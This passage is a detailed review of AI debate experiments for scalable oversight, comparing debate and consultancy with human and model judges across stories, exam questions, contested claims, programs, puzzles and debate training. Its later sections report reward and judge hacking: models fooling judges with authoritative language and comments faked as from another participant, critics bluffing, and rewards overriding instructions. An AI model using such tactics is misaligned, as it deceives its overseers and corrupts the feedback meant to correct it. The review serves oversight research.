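For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

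The judges were 194 online workers. They had 90 seconds to look through the story, so it was only partly hidden from them. In the three conditions, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

For about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and struck careful readers as the most tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so quotations helped but adding arguments did not.

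A survey of 91 of the workers fits this result. Those who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

The failure may have occurred because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid professional writers to rebut the original arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Every judge could look at the story and the quotations, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the arguments.

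After both rounds, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who did not. The rest of their responses were wrong answers or abstentions. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges would earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either payment scheme.

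Bad writing probably doesn't explain this. The researchers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals average ratings above 7 out of 10. About 90% of the rebuttals supporting correct answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. But because both sides nearly always had a reply, the judges rarely had a chance to see the one-sided pattern that Goldman describes.

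### Human debaters before a judge who has only quotations

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story and let the debate continue for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, and they served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer after every round. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice as much space per turn, so the judge received about as much text per round as in a debate.

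Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and some of the participants changed in between. After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the result was still barely significant at the usual 5% level. This is decent evidence for debate, but a few different verdicts could have weakened it considerably.

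Each judge also received a score,

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to guess than to question a consultant.

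The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

When a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. This helps explain why consultancy looked better with GPT-4 than with people.

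### Selecting debaters for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from model debaters. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In each turn it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model, without access to the story or the correct answer, picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters wrote each round's arguments simultaneously. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit.

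The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

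With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Michael has pointed out that the consultancy figure could hardly be far above 50%, because the judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time and that answer was wrong half the time. The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore partly reflects how readily this judge accepted a wrong answer when only one side was argued.

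Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four models by varying the amount of this kind of selection or letting the models revise their arguments. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate in consultancy when the adviser was more persuasive.

That result is encouraging for debate, because nobody needs to know the right answers to select for persuasiveness. Selection made the debaters better at defending both correct and incorrect answers, but it helped more with the correct ones, as we would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the more persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations, and longer ones. A debater with the correct answer usually has better passages to choose from, so getting better at finding passages would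 help that side more, even if neither side got better at arguing.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies. The first study's figures cover the half of the questions described above, and the second study's figures cover the final judgments under the original payments.

| Study | Judges | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison condition |
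|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% (quotations without arguments) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations without arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from the 19 participants | Quotations only | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
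| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 21 trained judges | Quotations only | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 76% | 54% (consultancy) |

The studies used different comparison conditions, which may explain much of their apparent disagreement. In the two 2022 studies, the comparison judges had the same kind of quotations from both sides, so those studies measured what arguments add to quotations. In the later studies, the comparison judges heard from one adviser, who could leave out any passage that favoured the other answer, while debate gave judges both sides' quotations and arguments. All four results could be correct if quotations from both sides help a great deal and arguments add little.

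Michael and colleagues suggest other reasons why they succeeded where the earlier studies had failed. Their debaters could never be sure that a round was the last, so they always risked having a lie exposed in the next one. Their judges could ask questions and, because they could not skim the story, had to pay attention to the debaters.

Later experiments give less support to the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found none between one turn and two, even with debaters trained to win. But all the judges in these comparisons of length were models, and people may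 make better use of a longer exchange.

The debaters' skill probably matters more. Debate had no advantage in 2023 with GPT-4 as the debater, but it had a clear one with GPT-4-Turbo, which made 16 attempts at each argument. When Khan and colleagues used two less persuasive debaters, human judges were less accurate. However, the writers in the 2022 studies were also skilled, so better debaters alone cannot explain the later positive results.

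### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Two of the research teams read transcripts of the cases that judges got wrong and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per case. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the honest debater had not responded adequately to the opponent, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Only 2% involved an invalid step in the judge's reasoning.

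In consultancy, by contrast, 74% of mistakes occurred because the judge failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who asks for passages supporting the other answer and gets none can't tell whether none exist or the consultant is hiding them.

Michael and colleagues had only about 25 mistakes from human debates and about as many from human consultancies, so their percentages are rougher. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Judges had overlooked a clear argument in 38% and had ended the debate after a single round in 25%. Judges had relied on superficial behaviour, the clearest case of indirect justification going wrong, in only 13%.

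The investigators knew the right answer and could read the story, so they could easily find a better quotation than the one the debater used. Even so, the two analyses agree that judges in consultancy went wrong most often because they never saw crucial evidence, and that the same problem was common in debate.

### Learning from the quotations or from the debaters

The judge knows that the words of a verified quotation are in the story. If the quotation settles the question, it gives the judge direct justification for the answer, regardless of which debater supplied it. Debate would then work mainly as a way of searching a long text. But the judge might also learn something from how well each side argues, as Goldman's novice does. The experiments measure the two effects together.

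An example from Parrish and colleagues shows how closely the two can mix. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who were after them. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The judge can see that this line mentions masters but not bounty hunters.

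But the writer defending the correct answer also claimed that bounty hunters never appear in the story, which no short quotation could prove. A judge who cannot read the story has to infer this from the opponent's failure to refute it. The opponent had read the story and had every reason to quote a passage about bounty hunters, but did not.

Most of the evidence suggests that quotations help the judge more than arguments do. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because they helped the dishonest side more. Human judges also seemed to value quotations, and 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them.

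The results for single-round debates are also hard to explain by dialectical superiority. When both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, neither can rebut the other. If a judge is as accurate after that round as after three, the accuracy cannot depend on noticing which debater answered the other's arguments.

Debate also has a smaller advantage, or none, when the judge can see the text. In the 2022 studies, the arguments did not help judges who could look through the story. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave it the story, and 76% when it judged a debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did best with the article, and that debate had mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden. If judges learned mainly from who argued better, debate should still help people who can skim the story but have not understood it.

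*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) interprets the design differently, saying that hiding the text forces the judge to decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". That would be true if the debaters offered only arguments, but when they also supply genuine quotations, the judge can use part of the source as well.

Judges did better in the human debates held by Michael and colleagues than in the human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). This result is harder to explain by quotations alone. The researchers suggest that debaters need less evidence because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent cannot refute it. Two opponents may also choose more useful passages than a single consultant does, because each looks for what the other would prefer to leave out.

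Researchers can also tell judges to ignore who argued better. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker wanted a judge to stay at 50% even if one debater had answered every point and argued much better, unless that debater had also made a complete case. Such a judge would accept only direct justification, so many debates would end without a verdict. Some true answers also need a longer case than any judge could follow.

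An experiment could separate these explanations by dividing judges of finished debates into three groups. One group would read the full debates, another only the passages the debaters quoted, and the third an equal amount of text selected by a neutral search program as relevant to either answer. If all three groups did equally well, debate would be no better than a good search. If the first two did equally well and beat the third, competition would improve the choice of evidence, but the arguments would add nothing. If the first group did best, the arguments would matter too, though the judges might still be learning from explanations of the quotations rather than from the debaters' performance.

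To test whether judges use Goldman's cue, the experimenters could keep all the quotations and remove one side's replies, choosing the side at random. Judges who then moved towards the other side would be responding to the fact that only that side replied. This would not show whether the cue is reliable, because the side left with replies would have been chosen at random. To find that out, the experimenters would need to take unaltered debates in which only one side replied and count how often that side was right.

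## Experiments in which no evidence is hidden from the judge

The story experiments withheld a text that the judge could have understood. The councillor and the shop owner can see the material but can't assess it. To study judges in their position, researchers choose judges who reason less well than the debaters or know less about the subject, and show them the whole question.

This also raises the standard that debate has to meet. Unlike a judge who can only guess at the plot of a story they have never seen, a judge who can see a maths problem might solve it alone. Since this judge may do better alone than with a bad adviser, debate has to improve on both.

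### Weak judges and exam questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debate questions in maths, logic and college subjects, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. They did better with debate than with consultancy, but the comparison with answering alone was mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate.
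- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the debates and that Gemini Pro 1.5 could benefit little from debates between copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength gained slightly or not at all. The researchers also suspect that judging was less familiar to the models than answering questions directly, which is what developers mostly train and test them on.

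Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen, which was correct 84% of the time. Judges who heard only that adviser tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When judges also heard an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some more of the correct ones. Since most of the answers were correct, the best judge was about as accurate either way, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

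More persuasive debaters didn't clearly make judges more accurate on these questions, although they did when the judge couldn't see the story. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they have no other way to get.

### People with opinions about COVID-19

People who listen to a dispute between experts often already have a view on it, and Levy's objection to Goldman was strongest for such disputes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether specific factual claims were true, for example claims about how well different masks work. They gave a first answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles and had reference sources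 to cite, so the judges were at some disadvantage in evidence as well as in knowledge.

The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after, over 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points, p = 0.2), but only because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy. When a consultant argued against an answer the judge had got right, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a lone AI adviser, but the experiment can't show this.

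The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so a person's general attitude to COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge a particular claim. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of stubborn false beliefs than one would expect from its recruitment.

Rahman and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge the debates while imitating the participants, using details such as their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. The imitations were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves, and agreed with the person they were imitating in only about two-thirds of debates. This result is a reason to be careful about using model judges, which are cheap, in place of people in experiments.

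### Ten technologies and 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment with more control over what the judges believed at the start. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair was about supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

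Before showing participants one of these pairs, the researchers asked them a more general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and dropped some responses at random where one group was too large. If nearly everyone had started out wrong, the experiment could hardly have shown whether debate moved people away from true beliefs as well as toward them.

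Participants then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant saw only one topic. The researchers kept 507 responses across five conditions, so the main comparison includes far fewer people.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had switched at random, because more of them started out wrong than right. But with random switching, only about 13 or 14 of those 23 people would have switched to the right statement, so the debates probably helped.

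Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Of 80 people, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

The case for debate over consultancy is still weaker than these figures suggest. The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because 48 of its 80 members had the general question right. It finished only nine points lower than the debate group, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who began with the wrong general belief improved the most, but only from 20.0% to 44.4%.

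Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. Because this is close to 57.6%, the researchers take it as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. But 58.4% wasn't significantly better than chance, and the uncertainty is wide enough that much of the benefit could have been lost.

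The rules required the dishonest debater to argue in line with the general falsehood, which may have made its lies easier to catch. In the airliner debate, it had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent replied that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. Many people have heard of Concorde, so in Goldman's terms that part of the dispute was exoteric for them. The dishonest debater might have done better if it could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them, and none of the questions needed a long chain of reasoning.

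### Three votes instead of one

People did best when the researchers combined their answers. After collecting the answers, the researchers put participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. The members of each group had never met. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028).

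Voting would help somewhat even without any effect specific to debate. If three people are each right 58% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 62% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence added only two more correct groups out of 72, so the experiment can't establish that weighting beats a simple majority. It plausibly does, though, because confident judges were more often right. Among participants who had read a debate and answered alone or before a group discussion with other people, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

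Small groups that discussed a debate for three to ten minutes became no more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose by about five points. A council might therefore do better if its members voted on the two engineers before discussing them.

### Model judges in the same debates

The researchers gave the same debates to AI judges. These models had usually learned the facts already, so the researchers also ran a version in which they instructed each judge to hold the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five of the judges.

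| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief, half true and half false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, and all were gains, by GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Smaller open models did worse, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% on its own to 47.5% after reading debates.

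An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate if its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. We would expect this if the judge tended to believe a lone adviser but sided with whichever of two advisers agreed with it.

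This is hard to interpret because the judge was told to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it tells judges something they didn't know. The human participants had mostly never thought about these topics, while the facts were probably in the models' training data. This would fit the story experiments, where most of the benefit seemed to come from the quotations. But software had checked those quotations, whereas a participant reading about Concorde had only the debater's word and their own memory to rely on.

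### A critic for computer programs and puzzles

Programs and logic puzzles let researchers study more closely how a judge uses an argument, because the judge could in principle check everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model proposed a solution and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could call the solution right or wrong. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone.

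The programs came from 976 programming-contest problems. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 problems. In each, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. F1 is calculated separately for each type of verdict as

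2PR / (P + R),

where, for "correct" verdicts, P is the share of the approved solutions that really are correct and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for "incorrect" verdicts. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%. But its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

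In the table, a gain of one point means an increase of 0.01 in macro-F1. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger model / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
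| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and had no clear effect on the last two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points in those two. In the first three, judges approved fewer wrong solutions with debate. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved a solution in 18.3% of consultancies but 8.3% of debates.

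The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the gains. On the programming tasks, when the researchers added a second consultant with its own solution, one judge did no better and the other did worse.

The researchers found that the pairs that benefited were those in which the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pair, so that difference didn't predict which pairs benefited.

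In the first pair, debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the judge with a copy of the stronger model. Debate scores barely changed, but consultancy scores rose because the new judge needed less help. Simpler instructions for the original judge also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate.

### Checking the critic or repeating it

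The researchers' second condition for success is that the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check instead of "testimony to summarize". In one of their examples, a program had to build a tree, meaning a branching diagram, from a given number of points. Each point is counted together with all the points below it, and these counts must add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5. The program rejected totals below 3, so it would accept a request for 3 or 4 and report that it had built a tree that can't exist.

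Without a critic, the judge reworked the examples printed in the problem, found that they came out right and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge made up its own test, with three points and a total of 3, and saw that the program would fail. This gave the judge direct justification, though only for a negative conclusion, as with the councillor's sum.

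The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program was supposed to print 1 when its input was 0, but it printed 4. The critic correctly said that the program failed on that input, but misreported the output as 0. The judge wrote out a table of test cases that showed the program printing 1, based on a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence.

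This example doesn't quite fit the description of a judge summarising testimony, because the judge rejected the critic's testimony and wrote what looks like a check. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus, sort the transcripts by whether the judge had really checked, and no person reviewed a sample of its labels. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the large drop for gpt-oss once a critic appeared, but they might explain the smaller differences.

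A judge who writes that the solution is wrong because the critic said so is more like Hardwig's layperson, who defers to a single expert, than Goldman's novice, who compares two performances. So although the distinction between checking and repeating resembles Goldman's distinction between direct and indirect justification, repeating a critic isn't indirect justification in his sense.

These judges aren't quite novices either. Those on the programming tasks could solve more than half of the problems alone, so they were more like junior colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but testing a proposed rule against the example grids is easier than finding the rule, so it could often check somebody else's answer, which a councillor can't do with a claim about welds.

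It is also unclear whether checking caused the gains. In the three successful pairs, judges with a critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, which they could have matched exactly by always copying the critic. Copying is enough to improve a judge's score when the critic is better than the judge. Checking matters more when the critic is no better, because the judge might still gain if the two make different mistakes and the judge can tell which of them is right in each case.

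In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so the experiment can't separate the two conditions. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, given only five pairs, and say they can't fully distinguish it from differences in general ability. A useful further test would pair a much better critic with a judge who rarely checks. If debate still helped, the judge's trust would explain the benefit, at least with honest critics.

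When Kenton and colleagues told their judges to think step by step before deciding, accuracy fell or stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges ignored the debaters' better reasoning in favour of their own. Similarly, a Qwen judge in the programming experiment invented a bug in a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had approved.

### One criticism without a reply

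Dialectical superiority is a pattern across an exchange, so a judge who relies on it should learn more from a longer one. In the programming and puzzle experiments, the judges learned almost everything from the critic's first statement. The researchers compared full debates with a version that stopped after that statement, before the proposer replied. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict in both versions in 94–99% of cases, and the replies made no measurable difference to their scores.

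As in the single-round debates about stories, the improvement can't have come from noticing which side ran out of replies.

In the pair with the weakest judge, replies did change verdicts. The judge switched from rejecting the solution to approving it in 104 cases and the other way in 28, but it made almost exactly as many mistakes as before. The replies seem to have been persuasive but not informative.

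One puzzle shows why a judge might learn little from which debater keeps replying. The critic had worked out the correct rule, but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and declared the solution wrong. The proposer quoted the row to show that it contained no such 7, but the critic repeated the accusation. Someone counting replies would conclude that the critic had an answer to everything, even though it could have found its mistake by rereading the row. Language models also rarely fall silent as Marsh did.

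The experiments with people do less to rule out an effect of the cue. Both the COVID-19 study and the study of ten technologies always used three rounds, so neither shows what a single round would have achieved. People who can't check a program may also pay more attention to which debater answers the other's arguments than these model judges did.

The finding also concerns only judges reading debates between models not trained to debate. The researchers warn that replies could still be useful in training even if they don't change verdicts, and that better verdicts don't guarantee better models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that an extra rebuttal turn helped in training when the judge was deliberately weakened.

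## What happens when models are trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training can make dialectical superiority worthless as evidence, much as coaching could make Okafor's performance worthless as evidence. A model that wins by always having an objection will learn to produce objections, and they need to be sound only if the judge can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

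Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted to encourage. For instance, a coding model might alter the tests its program must pass. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a judge decides the reward and the model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The errors have to be systematic because a model couldn't learn to exploit a judge who approved one wrong answer in ten at random.

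This happens easily when nobody argues back. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when a model judge accepted their solutions. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were fooled less, but even the best of the main judges accepted a solution that was right until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. An opponent with something to gain would presumably have caught that error.

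### Debaters trained on hidden stories

The first success with trained debaters came in 2024, on the hidden-story questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had a small model write pairs of alternative speeches and trained it towards whichever speech left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge became four percentage points more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers. A lone consultant trained in a similar way became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

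The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant learned to repeat itself. By the end of training, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' gains also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned one judge's quirks.

Replying to the opponent seems to have added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time with debates and 75% with two opposing consultants who never saw each other's speeches. The experimenters assigned the sides, so the results don't show whether a model that chooses its own answer will learn to choose a true one.

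### A proposer and a critic on mathematics

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward. The researchers trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic in debates over competition-style maths problems. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic then commented on it. Each could reason privately before writing.

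The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the remainder, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Working alone, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that but soon passed it.

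The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. The table gives accuracy on validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
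| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small and rests on four runs with a critic, three without, and one with the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

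The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. They would probably train past the 72.6% peak and end up with a worse model. With a critic, the developer could stop late without losing much accuracy.

To measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

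(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it approves and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to please it, so that it approves 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, approval rises from 75% to 93% but the score drops to 0.25. The judge's score declined steadily in this way when there was no critic. With a critic it held up for much longer.

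Without a critic, the proposer learned to use authoritative language and to write comments that appeared to come from another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. These tricks may stop working when a critic can point them out, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why debate helped.

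Rewards also overrode instructions. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because every vote for the proposer reduced its reward. The effect was more welcome when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a fairly mild test, because a model following a bad instruction may be easier to correct than one that learned to deceive in earlier training.

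### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, training with the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the reply didn't help, because one criticism already kept the judge's verdicts stable.

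This result supports longer exchanges more than the experiments with untrained debaters did, since replies hardly mattered in those. A second speech is more useful to a judge that can't work out the answer. But the speeches were unpleasant to read, because the critic bluffed about what the proposer had written and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but admit they had hoped the debaters would behave better.

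### When the critic hacks the judge

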